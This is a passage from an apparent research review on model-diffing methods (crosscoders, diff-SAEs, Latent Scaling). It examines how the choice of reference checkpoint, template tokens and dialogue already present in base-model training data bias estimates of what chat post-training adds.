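One could reply that the usual comparison isn't biased. If a concept was already at full strength in the released base model, the post-training run didn't add it, and a method that attributes none of it to the run is correct.

This is right, and for many practical purposes people want to know the run effect. A developer who suspects that a new post-training recipe made a model more sycophantic needs to know what that recipe changed. An auditor comparing snapshots, as in the Claude audit described earlier, needs the same kind of information. If two chat models come from the same base model, $B$ is the same for both, so any difference in the run effect comes from the recipes.

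Some published claims also need only a comparison of the base and chat models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* finds that the late attention heads involved in retrieving an answer barely differ between Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version. The ten strongest have an average effect of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the chat model. The paper concludes that post-training did not install the sycophancy mechanism from scratch. This claim is about the effect of the post-training run, so it holds whatever data the base model had seen.

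The reply fails when the claim is about where a concept came from, or about how the same post-training data would affect a different base model.

The run effect can also mislead people who compare model families. The BatchTopK crosscoders in the previous section produced 134 chat-only latents for Gemma 2 2B and 17 for Llama 3.2 1B. Google's chat tuning may have taught its model more new concepts than Meta's did, but the numbers could also differ because Llama's base model had seen more dialogue, or because the models and their crosscoders differ in other ways.

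### A worked example

Take the concept "the user has made a mistake", and suppose its strength is 0 before mid-training, 0.6 in the released base model and 1.0 in the chat model. To keep things simple, assume that the concept has the same direction in all three models, that it is active on the same tokens, and that the dictionary captures its strength accurately. Compared with the released base model, the Latent Scaling ratio and the relative norm difference are:

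$$\nu = \frac{0.6}{1.0} = 0.6 \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1.0 - 0.6}{1.0}\right) = 0.7$$

Compared with the pre-dialogue checkpoint, they are:

$$\nu = \frac{0}{1.0} = 0 \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1.0 - 0}{1.0}\right) = 1$$

A relative norm difference of 0.7 falls between the shared band (up to 0.6) and the chat-only band (from 0.9). Researchers who examined just the chat-only latents would miss this latent. The same concept in the same chat model gets a perfect chat-only score when the earlier checkpoint is the reference.

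Under these assumptions, $\Delta = 1 - \nu/2$ for any concept that is stronger in the chat model. A concept therefore falls outside the chat-only band once its strength in the base model exceeds a fifth of its strength in the chat model. This kind of search can miss a concept even if the base model learned it only weakly during mid-training.

A diff-SAE has a similar problem. The difference it trains on contains the concept at strength 0.4 if the reference is the released base model, and at strength 1.0 if the reference is the pre-dialogue checkpoint. Training minimizes squared error, so a latent for this concept removes only 0.4² = 16% as much error with the released base model as with the checkpoint. If the dictionary has too few latents for every concept, this one might not get a latent.

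Now suppose the chat model has 100 concepts that it learned from dialogue:

| When the model learned the concept | Number of concepts | Strength in the released base model | ν against the released base model | ν against the pre-dialogue checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully in mid-training | 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Partly in mid-training | 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only in post-training | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

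Dumas and colleagues count a latent as chat-only if its ratio is at most 0.3. With that cut-off, researchers would find 30 of the 100 concepts by comparing the chat model with its released base model, and all 100 by comparing it with the pre-dialogue checkpoint.

The count of 30 also understates the run effect, because post-training introduced 30 concepts and strengthened another 30. The cut-off is designed to find new concepts, so it excludes those that were only strengthened. The count also depends on how strong mid-training had already made the strengthened concepts. If their strengths in the base model were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about nine would fall below the cut-off and be counted as new, which would raise the count to 39.

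The table doesn't give enough information to work out the fresh-start effect. Post-training a dialogue-free model might produce all 100 concepts if the post-training data covered each one thoroughly, but it would produce fewer if some appeared only in the mid-training data.

Intermediate ratios are common in real models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, 301 latents had ratios below 0.2, 979 below 0.4, and 2,035 below 0.6. Many of the latents with intermediate ratios may represent concepts the base model already had in a weaker form or used in fewer contexts. It is unknown whether the base model learned them from dialogue or from other text.

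Latents with intermediate ratios also affect the chat model's behavior. When Dumas and colleagues added latents from their smaller diff-SAE to the base model's activations, those with ratios below 0.3 closed 37% of the gap in KL divergence between the models' outputs, those below 0.6 closed 55%, and all of them closed 82%. The latents that a 0.3 cut-off would select therefore accounted for less than half of the recovered effect.

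### Old concepts on new tokens

In the worked example, we assumed that a concept is active on the same tokens in every model. Template tokens can break this assumption. Suppose mid-training presented conversations as plain text, as Olmo 3's did, and post-training then introduced special tokens to mark the turns. The chat model might learn to represent the user's mistake on the token that ends the user's turn, just before it has to reply. The base model may represent the same mistake only on ordinary words, because it never learned to use that token.

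Latent Scaling would then give a low ratio to a concept that both models have. Suppose the latent is active on one ordinary word, with an activation of 1, and on one template token, with an activation of 2. The chat model has the concept on both, at matching strengths, while the base model has it only on the word. If the direction has length 1, then:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}} = \frac{(1 \times 1) + (2 \times 0)}{(1 \times 1) + (2 \times 2)} = 0.2$$

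The template token contributes four times as much as the word because the formula multiplies the latent's activation by the strength of the concept, and both are twice as large on the template token. With a cut-off of 0.3, the latent would count as chat-only, even though the base model represents the concept on the word as strongly as the chat model does.

This could affect many latents. As described earlier, 40% of Gemma's chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, meaning that more than half of their activations occur there. In both crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma, most of the latents with the lowest ratios are of this kind.

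The same pattern appears among the 15 chat-only latents that they describe individually. The table shows the three with the lowest reconstruction ratios and the three with the highest:

| What the latent responds to | Reconstruction ratio | Share of activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model has refused a request | 0.06 | 96.6% |
| Requests for detailed information | 0.08 | 93.3% |
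| Requests to rewrite a text | 0.14 | 58.7% |
| False statements by the user | 0.33 | 16.0% |
| Requests with missing information | 0.38 | 24.8% |
| Questions about the model's own experiences | 0.43 | 27.5% |

Across all 15 latents, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.75. The sample is small, and the latents were chosen because they were easy to interpret, but the correlation suggests that the latents that look most specific to the chat model tend to be tied to its format.

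Two of the 15 latents respond to false statements by the user. One has 16% of its activations on template tokens and a reconstruction ratio of 0.33. The other has 47.5% of its activations on template tokens, a ratio of 0.22, and the highest relative norm difference of all 134 latents. Post-training may have taught Gemma something new about false statements, or it may have copied an existing representation onto tokens that the base model can't use, and either would produce these scores.

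In a variant of the earlier patching test, Minder and colleagues measured how much these tokens contribute to the chat model's behavior. They kept the chat model's activations on template tokens and replaced its activations everywhere else with the base model's. The KL divergence from the unmodified chat model was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over tokens 2 through 10. Keeping the activations on this handful of tokens in each conversation worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the 1,588 most chat-specific of the 3,176 latents they had tested, though a substantial gap from the chat model remained.

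So the latents on template tokens are probably not just noise. But the experiment doesn't show that the information on those tokens is new, since moving an old concept to the end of the user's turn could change the reply just as much as learning a new one. Some of the improvement may also come from removing the base model's activations on unfamiliar tokens. If those activations are nonsense, replacing them will help regardless of what the replacements contain.

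*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* shows how prompt format can interfere with a comparison of behavior. The paper examines whether post-training caused Qwen3-1.7B to answer introspective questions with talk of philosophy and consciousness. Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish on chat-formatted prompts, so it received each question as plain text after an instruction to answer, while the chat model received it in chat format. "Philosophy" appeared in under 9% of the base model's answers and 34% of the chat model's, and "experience" appeared in 15% and 35%, respectively.

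According to the paper, this is consistent with post-training amplifying an existing habit, but the comparison mixes the effects of post-training and format. The paper suggests giving the base model a few examples in a matching format, but does not include that test.

Template tokens can't account for every chat-only latent, because the BatchTopK crosscoders still found such latents in both Llama models after Minder and colleagues replaced several template tokens with ordinary ones, such as "####". They made the replacement because the template tokens' embeddings (the vectors through which a model first represents each token) were very different from the rest.

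They also examined an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained on the same Gemma models without the official chat template. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They think the missing template and the smaller dictionary could partly explain the lower percentage. L1 crosscoders also produce many false chat-only latents, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how many concepts are new in the chat model.

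### Running the same conversation in both formats

Researchers can check for this error by running each conversation twice, once with the chat template and once as plain text. The plain version should resemble the dialogue formats the base model was trained on, such as turns separated by blank lines or labeled "User" and "Assistant". They can then compute each latent's ratio in both formats, separately for ordinary words and for the tokens between turns.

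If a latent has a low ratio in both formats, the template probably isn't the reason it looks new. If its ratio is low with the template but high in plain text, the base model already had the concept, and post-training probably attached it to new tokens. In the example above, the ratio would rise from 0.2 to 1 if the plain version contained only the ordinary word.

Some latents may not be active in plain text, especially those with more than 90% of their activations on template tokens, and their ratios would then be undefined. Researchers could instead give each model the format it was trained on and compare activations at matching positions. For example, they could compare the chat model's activations on the token that ends the user's turn with the base model's activations on the last token before the assistant's reply in plain text.

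A crosscoder isn't suited to this because its encoder needs both models' activations on the same token. The sparse autoencoder that Dumas and colleagues trained on the chat model would work better. It computes a latent's activation from the chat model alone, so researchers could use Latent Scaling to look for the latent's direction in the base model's activations at the matching position. They would need to try several positions, because the base model might represent the concept a few words earlier.

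Dumas and colleagues also list interference from template tokens among the possible reasons why their experiment with a base-model sparse autoencoder failed.

### New concepts and shifted ones

Template tokens are a special case of a problem from the previous section, that a crosscoder can't tell a new concept from an old one that chat tuning made active in different places. Minder and colleagues list this general problem among the main limitations of their work and leave it unsolved.

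When two models use a concept in overlapping contexts, a crosscoder ideally learns three latents, one for the shared contexts and one for each model's own contexts. The latent for the chat model's own contexts has no base direction, so it counts as chat-only even though the base model uses the concept elsewhere. BatchTopK favors this solution when the dictionary has room for the extra latent, and the result isn't a fault in training.

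Latent Scaling won't correct the label, because it measures the base model's activations only on tokens where the latent is active. By definition, the base model doesn't use the concept on those tokens, so the ratio is near zero. A low ratio shows that the base model didn't represent the concept there, but it may still do so in other contexts.

Suppose a base model learned from internet forums to recognize when one commenter corrects another, and chat tuning extended this to users who make mistakes in conversation with an assistant. The latent for users' mistakes would look completely new. Choosing an earlier reference wouldn't help, because a pre-dialogue checkpoint would also have learned the concept from forums without applying it to users. A ratio of zero against that checkpoint could mean that dialogue taught the model the concept, or only that dialogue taught the model to apply a concept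 it already had in a new setting.

There is some evidence that such shifts happen. In a few of the L1 crosscoder's matching pairs, the two latents were almost never strongly active at the same time.

aranguri's *Tied Crosscoder* modified the crosscoder so that a single concept can be active on different tokens in the two models. Each concept has three activations, one for tokens where both models use it and one for each model alone. In Gemma 2 2B, one concept's chat-only activation occurred when an assistant refused a request, while its base-only activation occurred on refusals in other question-and-answer text. Another refusal concept's base-only activation occurred on legal and medical disclaimers.

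These examples suggest that the chat model's refusals draw on several kinds of refusal that the base model had already learned. No concept in these experiments was active more often in the chat model alone than in both models together. However, the training penalty was designed to favor the shared part, so this result is weaker evidence against new concepts than it would be without the penalty.

Most of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are probably not exact copies of concepts elsewhere in the dictionary. If they were old concepts in new places, one would expect some of them to have nearly the same direction as a latent that the base model also uses. Minder and colleagues found no such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, though they did find some in the L1 crosscoder. The 134 latents could still represent old concepts if their directions shifted during post-training,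 or if the dictionary was too small to include the matching latents.

### The size of the bias is unknown

No published study appears to have scored the same chat model against both a dialogue-free and a dialogue-trained reference. The example with 100 concepts shows how large the understatement could be under invented assumptions, but nobody has measured it in a real model.

Even the direction of the overall error is uncertain. In the example, a comparison with the released base model found 30 of the 100 concepts. If post-training moved 10 of the 40 concepts from mid-training onto template tokens, and their ratios fell below 0.3, the count would rise to 40. This is closer to the total dialogue effect, but the 10 extra concepts would count as new to post-training even though the base model already had them at full strength. Olmo 3 was trained on plain-text conversations in mid-training and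 on the template tokens later, so a comparison of its base and chat versions could contain both errors.

The closest studies each provide part of what such a measurement would need. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows persona vectors, directions that represent character traits, through 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and 15 of another open model, Apertus-8B. The Olmo checkpoints range from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, and the last three run from about the end of pretraining into the later stages. The study can show when a trait's direction forms, but it doesn't search for every difference between a chat model and an earlier checkpoint.

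*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* compares one finished model with several reference checkpoints. In one of its tests on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the score for how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the finished model's sycophancy was 0.15 for the base model, 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.92 after preference optimization. The choice of reference matters, but the earliest one is the released base model, which had already trained on dialogue. Olmo 3's developers also released a checkpoint roughly every 4 billion tokens throughout pretraining, so earlier references are available.

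## Finding out what dialogue the base model saw

Because dialogue in the base model's data can push the scores in either direction, researchers should find out what the model trained on before they interpret a comparison. They can do this in five steps:

1. Read the data tables in the developer's technical report, for every stage before post-training.
2. Classify each source as dialogue, single-task instructions, reasoning traces or none of these.
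3. Note the format of any dialogue, especially whether it included template tokens.
4. Search the training data if it is public.
5. Write down what the developer hasn't disclosed, and don't count it as absent.

Olmo 3 is a good model to practice on because its developers published the data as well as the tables.

### Reading the data tables

No source in Olmo 3's first training stage consists of dialogue. Web pages make up 76% of the tokens, and the rest is scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Ettinger and colleagues kept chat data and question-answer pairs out of this stage. Most such datasets are too small to matter among trillions of tokens, and they affect benchmark scores so strongly that including them would make it hard to judge the other sources.

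Dialogue enters the training data during mid-training. The table sorts the 24 sources in Olmo 3's mid-training mix by kind and compares them with the mix for its predecessor, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

| Kind of data | Olmo 3 (100 billion tokens) | OLMo 2 7B (50 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (Tülu 3 fine-tuning data) | 1.1% | none listed |
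| Single-task instructions (Flan) | 5.0% | 16.6% |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | none listed |
| Other questions and answers | 13.9% | 2.5% |
| Mathematics | 19.2% | 20.8% |
| Code | 20.0% | almost none |
| Web pages, papers and encyclopedias | 32.5% | 60.2% |

The two mixes used for the larger OLMo 2 models were 16.7% and 11.3% Flan, which is not among the sources for OLMo 2's first stage. OLMo 2's base models were therefore trained on a lot of single-task instruction data late in training but, as far as the tables show, on no conversations between a user and an assistant. Olmo 3 Base was trained on less Flan and over a million such conversations.

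A source's name may not show whether it contains dialogue. OLMo 2's mathematics data includes a source called TuluMath, which sounds like chat data but contains synthetic problems with worked solutions from GPT-4o. Another mathematics source does contain conversations, though its name doesn't suggest it. A language model produced it by rewriting about 6.5 billion tokens of grade-school problems in a conversational style, and one of the prompts specified a conversation between two students. Olmo 3 reuses this source and adds 0.9 billion tokens of conversational English about solutions to harder problems.

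These conversations don't have a user and an assistant, so they don't count as dialogue data. But Olmo 3's mix has more than six times as many tokens of them as of Tülu 3 data, and a model could plausibly learn from them how speakers take turns or correct each other.

A single row can also cover very different kinds of material. For example, the name "Tulu 3 SFT" doesn't show whether Olmo 3 Base saw refusals. To find out, researchers need to open the version of the dataset in the mid-training mix, because Olmo 3's developers added back examples that had been dropped from the final Tülu 3 release.

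The stage after mid-training also includes dialogue, though its purpose is to teach the model to handle long documents. Another sample of the mid-training mix makes up 66% of its data, or 33 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. If the sample has the same proportions as the full mix, it adds about 0.4 billion tokens of Tülu 3 data to the 1.1 billion from mid-training. A further 12% of the stage's data is scientific papers with inserted tasks, some of them written as a dialogue between a professor and a student.

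Tülu 3 supplies roughly one token in 4,000 across Olmo 3's base training, and about one in 100 over the final 150 billion tokens. The number of examples is easier to compare with post-training. The mid-training mix contains 1.45 million Tülu 3 documents, while *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports just over a million examples in Alibaba's entire supervised fine-tuning set for Qwen2.5.

### Why developers add this data

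Ettinger and colleagues included Tülu 3 and Flan to prepare the model for instruction tuning. They included the reasoning traces to prepare it for Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, and for experiments that apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

They used small trial runs to choose sources. In a typical trial, they mixed 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a checkpoint on the mixture, and compared it with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Adding Flan improved question answering in these trials.

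GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote one set of reasoning traces targeting seven skills, including backtracking and goal management. The traces raised scores on a mathematics benchmark by about 14 points over a baseline that already contained mathematics and code. If a crosscoder finds a backtracking latent that Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 Think share, these traces are an obvious candidate for its source.

To test the combined effect of all this data, the developers also trained on 100 billion tokens of an earlier version of the mix, once with the instruction data and reasoning traces and once without. The average benchmark score was 50.7 with them and 48.8 without. Mathematics scores rose the most, from 43.1 to 48.7, while the other categories rose by 1.1 to 2.7 points.

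This explains why a developer would want such data in a base model, but it shows little about the effect of dialogue. The experiment removed Tülu 3, Flan and the traces together, and dialogue was probably the smallest of the three. The large gain in mathematics suggests that the traces produced much of the improvement. And the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics and code, so a model could learn to recognize a user's mistake or a harmful request without its score changing much.

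Walsh and colleagues ran a comparison for OLMo 2 that comes closer to isolating the effect of instruction data. They started with a mix of web text, reference works and mathematics, and replaced about 7% of it with Flan and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The average score stayed at 75.7 on multiple-choice tasks and rose from 69.7 to 70.2 on tasks that require a written answer. The score on 200 grade-school mathematics problems fell from 52.0 to 46.5, a difference of 11 problems that could be mostly chance. These effects are small, like the near-zero effect of Flan on fine-tuning loss described in the first section.

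### Checking the format

The Tülu 3 conversations in Olmo 3's mid-training data have no template tokens or role names. Blank lines separate the messages, and only the content shows who is speaking.

The developers settled on this format after the test described in the first section, in which special tokens wiped out the model's GSM8K score. Ettinger and colleagues saw a milder drop on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what code does. The score fell from 32.89 to 18.91 with special tokens, but only to 29.65 with the template in ordinary text. They concluded that the damage came from tokens the model had never seen in pretraining, not from the template's layout.

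The result suggests a quick check for models with undisclosed training data. If a base model produces chat tokens without being prompted to, it has probably trained on them. A model that doesn't produce them may still have trained on dialogue, since Olmo 3 Base trained on many conversations that contained no chat tokens. The dialogue's format also determines which of the errors from the previous section to expect.

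### Searching an open corpus

Data tables describe sources in a few words, so the next step is to search the text itself. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, mid-training and post-training.

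The tool uses an index because reading through that much text for every query would be far too slow. The index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. A search can then jump to where a passage would fall in that order, and the longest match for the passage must be next to that point. The tool processes an answer of about 450 tokens in 4.5 seconds on average. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each.

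For model diffing, researchers could search for the sentences that most activate a latent, or for phrases typical of chatbots, such as "As an AI language model". Matches in the first stage would suggest accidental exposure, and matches in the mid-training data would suggest deliberate exposure. The underlying search engine can also count how often a phrase occurs, which is more informative than seeing ten examples.

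This kind of search can show that the model could have learned something from its training data, but not that it did. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. A failed search is also weak evidence that the data contained nothing similar, because the tool finds only exact wording and an assistant can decline a request in thousands of ways.

### What is known about Gemma, Qwen and Llama

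Most published comparisons use models whose training data outsiders can't search. The best-studied of these models is Gemma 2 2B. *Gemma 2* (2024) lists web documents, code and science articles as training data for the base model, and its pretraining section doesn't mention instructions or dialogue. However, that section covers only what changed since the first generation, so the omission is only weak evidence that the data contained none. *Gemma* (2024), which describes the first generation, lists web documents, mathematics and code.

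Gemma 2 2B could also have learned about dialogue indirectly. Google trained it by knowledge distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) assigns to each possible next token. If $x_c$ is the text so far and $x$ a possible next token, training minimizes:

$$-\sum_x P_{\text{teacher}}(x \mid x_c)\, \log P_{\text{student}}(x \mid x_c)$$

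In ordinary training, the student would learn only from the token that came next. Here it also learns which other tokens the teacher gave high probability. A teacher trained on conversations might give some probability to an assistant-like reply after a question on a web page, and the student would learn to do the same. This is unconfirmed, since the pretraining section doesn't identify the 2B model's teacher or describe its training data. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar recipe for Gemma 3, also with distillation.

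The 134 chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B were therefore new relative to a base model whose exposure to dialogue is unknown.

Alibaba has disclosed more about Qwen2. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) says that pretraining included "high-quality multi-task instruction data", as in previous Qwen models, to improve instruction following and learning from examples in the prompt. It doesn't give the amount or format of this data, so it isn't clear whether any of it was dialogue.

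The pretraining section of *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* doesn't say whether Qwen2.5 continued the practice. It describes pretraining data that included synthetic text made with two Qwen2 chat models, as well as data from the specialized Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder models. Qwen2.5's base models therefore trained on text written by chat models, whether or not any of it was in the form of a conversation. They might have learned some of an assistant's style from that text, and that style would then look shared in a comparison with the chat version.

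*Olmo 3* reports second-hand that Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both went through mid-training, Llama 3.1 after its long-document stage and Qwen3 before. Ettinger and colleagues cite Qwen3 as a model whose pretraining and mid-training data are not public, and note that Qwen3 32B has no released base model to compare it with. Mid-training doesn't have to include dialogue, so knowing that Llama 3.1 had a mid-training stage isn't enough to tell whether its base model saw any. Researchers who use either family should check the developer's own report and record dialogue exposure as unknown until they have.

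### Testing a model from the outside

When the training data is secret, researchers can try membership inference, which uses a model's predictions to guess whether it was trained on a particular text. Models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it. One of the simplest methods compares how well the model predicts a text with how well a file-compression program shrinks it.

These methods don't yet work well enough to settle what dialogue a base model saw. In *OLMo-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, where the right answers are known. They matched training texts with similar texts that the model hadn't seen. The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68, meaning that they ranked a random training text above a random unseen text 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

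Detection worked best on mid-training data, but mainly because curated mathematics problems are easy to detect. Shi and colleagues left out Flan because they couldn't find training examples of matching length. On post-training data, which included real conversations between users and ChatGPT, the compression method averaged 0.67.

Combining the results for thousands of conversations from a public dataset would make a weak signal easier to detect. But researchers would need to compare them with very similar conversations that the model had definitely not seen. When Shi and colleagues used training texts that no longer matched the unseen ones, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, so a badly chosen comparison could easily produce a false result.

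### Chatbot text from the web

Even if a developer adds no dialogue to the training data, the web crawls may contain some. Olmo 3's web pages, for example, come from crawls up to the end of December 2024, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

Olmo 3's quality filter may have increased the share of such text. The developers trained a classifier to recognize good web pages, using positive examples that included real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat and synthetic conversations from UltraChat. They then discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The classifier probably favors pages that read like a chatbot's answers, so a checkpoint from the end of Olmo 3's first stage may have been trained on chatbot text even though no dialogue had been deliberately added by then.

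The part-base, part-chat Gemma described in the first section claimed to be ChatGPT, which suggests that Gemma's base model may also have been accidentally exposed to dialogue. When Dumas and colleagues had replaced half of the layers, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's blunter style. It correctly identified itself as Google's Gemma only after the replacements had reached layers 20 to 25, near the end of the model.

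Their explanation is that the chat model's early layers represent "I am a chatbot", and the base model's remaining layers turn this into the chatbot they learned most about in pretraining. Google's data filtering is consistent with this. In post-training, Google removed synthetic examples in which a model misidentified itself, but *Gemma 2* lists no such filter for pretraining.

Still, this is weak evidence that Gemma's base model saw dialogue. Dumas and colleagues report the result in a footnote without saying how many answers they sampled, and a hybrid of two models may behave in ways that neither would alone. The base model could also have learned to associate chatbots with ChatGPT from news articles, without seeing a conversation.

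DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a much larger model, provides more direct evidence that a base model can play the assistant. In an informal test, it received "How do I make a quick buck?" in a common chat format and replied with a neatly formatted list of suggestions, such as freelancing and selling things online. It also received a prompt that imitated code for sending a question to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and wrote a reply in which "Haiku" said it was an AI language model with no personal wishes.

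The tester picked each of these answers from two to ten attempts, mostly to avoid odd formatting, so they don't show how often the model behaves this way. The model also often confused the two roles unless a comment in the code explained that the user was offering to grant a wish. The answers are good evidence that the model can imitate a chatbot, but they don't show whether it learned this from web pages or from dialogue that DeepSeek added on purpose.

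Using an older model is one way to avoid accidental exposure. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares davinci-002 to steel made before the first atomic tests, which scientists value because it is free of radioactive contamination. The analogy relies on an assumption about the model's history, not a measurement of its training data. Researchers outside OpenAI also had access only to the model's outputs, so they can use davinci-002 as a reference for writing style but not for comparing activations.

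## Choosing the reference checkpoint

Once researchers know what dialogue a base model was trained on, they can decide which model to compare the chat model with. The released base model is the usual choice and often the right one. They could also use an earlier checkpoint, a specially trained control, an older model, or an intermediate version of the chat model. Each is suited to a different question, and several differ from the chat model in ways unrelated to dialogue.

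Most developers release only a base model and a chat model, so only a few model families offer other checkpoints to use as the reference. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 have the most complete sets of checkpoints. The others are Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model from the video platform Bilibili; SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face; the Trinity models from Arcee AI; and Pythia, an older set of research models from EleutherAI.

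| Reference | Question it answers | What else separates it from the chat model | Where to get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released base model | What did this post-training run change? | Nothing | Most open model families |
| Last checkpoint before mid-training | Which concepts did the model have before the developer added dialogue? | Mathematics, code, long documents, learning-rate decay, weight averaging | OLMo 2, Olmo 3, SmolLM3 |
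| Checkpoint from before the learning rate falls | Which concepts did the model have before the final decay? | The same, sometimes with trillions of tokens of other text | Index-1.9B, Trinity Large, Trinity Mini |
| Control with the same schedule but no instruction data | What did instruction data and post-training add together? | Chance differences between two training runs | Index-1.9B-Pure |
| Model trained before chatbots | Can a model learn this concept without reading chatbot text? | Size, architecture, tokens and all of the data | Pythia |
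| Supervised fine-tuning checkpoint | What did preference optimization and reinforcement learning change? | Nothing | OLMo 2, Olmo 3 |

The checkpoint before mid-training is often also the one before the learning rate falls.

### The base model, the fine-tuned checkpoint and the older model

Post-training starts from the released base model, so every difference between that model and the chat model comes from post-training. This is true even if the developer made the base model by averaging the parameters of several training runs.

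A supervised fine-tuning checkpoint has the same advantage for the stages that follow it. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) uses OLMo 2 to study how models process instructions because OLMo 2's developers built each post-trained version directly from the one before. But a comparison with this checkpoint leaves out the effect of supervised fine-tuning, which can be most of the change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) counts how often OLMo 2 7B fails to recall information from its prompt. The base model failed 194 times in 400, the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint 58 times, and the final chat model 48 times. Using the fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference would therefore show only 10 of the 146 fewer failures.

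Other behaviors change mostly in the later stages. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked each version of OLMo 2 1B questions such as "Are you conscious?" Affirmative answers fell from 25.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in the final chat model. Over the same stages, the share of samples across all her prompts in which the model called itself an AI rose only from 31.1% to 33.8%. Supervised fine-tuning had already raised that share from 1.8% in the base model, but part of that increase came from the prompt format, because the base model received plain text and the later versions received the chat template. Without the template, the fine-tuned checkpoint's share was 7.1%.

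Researchers can use an older model to test whether a model needs chatbot text in its training data to learn a concept. Pythia suits this because its training corpus, the Pile, dates from before assistant transcripts were common. Šekrst searched 383 billion tokens of the Pile and found no instance of "as an AI language model", a phrase that occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. Pythia-410M called itself an AI in 62 of 42,500 samples, and all 62 looked accidental when Šekrst read them. OLMo 2 1B did so in 765 of 40,000 samples taken across its base training, and 74% of those 765 came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot.

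OLMo 2 1B is more than twice the size of Pythia-410M and was trained on far more text, so the difference may not be due only to chatbot text on the web. Finding a concept in Pythia is more informative, because it shows that a model can learn the concept without assistant dialogue. Comparing activations is harder still, because the two families have different architectures and split text into different tokens. Researchers would need a crosscoder built for that purpose, such as Jiralerspong and Bricken's.

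### What an earlier checkpoint leaves out

If a base model has been trained on dialogue, one simple option is to use a checkpoint from before the dialogue was introduced. The main drawback is that this checkpoint also predates the mathematics, code and long documents that came later, along with the learning-rate decay and any weight averaging. The effects of all these are then misattributed to chat tuning.

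The earlier formula for the total dialogue effect, $C - P$, has this problem when $P$ comes from a real checkpoint. It assumes that only dialogue and post-training changed the concept afterward. Let $K$ be the concept's strength in a control model that had all the same later base training except the dialogue. Then:

$$C - P = (C - K) + (K - P)$$

Dialogue and post-training added $C - K$. The rest, $K - P$, is the effect of everything else in late base training. An early checkpoint can't separate the two.

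Take two made-up concepts and assume, as before, that their directions stay the same:

| Concept | Strength before mid-training ($P$) | Strength in the control ($K$) | Strength in the chat model ($C$) | ν against the early checkpoint | ν against the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has made a mistake | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A step in this proof is wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

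With a cut-off of 0.3, comparing the chat model with the early checkpoint counts both concepts as new, while comparing it with the control correctly counts only the first.

Benchmark scores for OLMo 2 1B show the same error in a real model. *How2Everything* (2026) scores models on writing step-by-step procedures. OLMo 2 1B scored 1.59 at the end of its first training stage, 6.39 after mid-training (the released base model) and 5.96 after post-training. Post-training therefore lowered the score by 0.43. But the chat model scored 4.37 points higher than the first-stage checkpoint, so a researcher who compared only those two would credit post-training with an improvement that came from mid-training.

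Dialogue can't easily explain that improvement, because Shi and colleagues list the same 50-billion-token mid-training sample for the 1B and 7B models, and that sample has no listed dialogue.

Learning-rate decay changes a model even when the data stays the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, trained a very small model on a trillion tokens under three learning-rate schedules. Under the schedule that held the rate constant for most of training, the loss stayed higher than under the other two until the decay began, then dropped quickly. All three runs finished at about the same loss. A checkpoint from before the decay is therefore less finished than its token count would suggest.

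Late base training can also rearrange the activations. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 29 checkpoints of SmolLM3 using several measures of how far languages share representations. On one measure, training on reasoning data late in base training expanded the high-scoring zone from 22 layers to 30. They argue that high scores on this measure mostly reflect activations that vary along very few directions, and don't establish that languages share representations. Either way, the geometry changed before post-training began. If such changes also rotate a concept's direction, Latent Scaling could miss the concept in an early checkpoint and score it as new.

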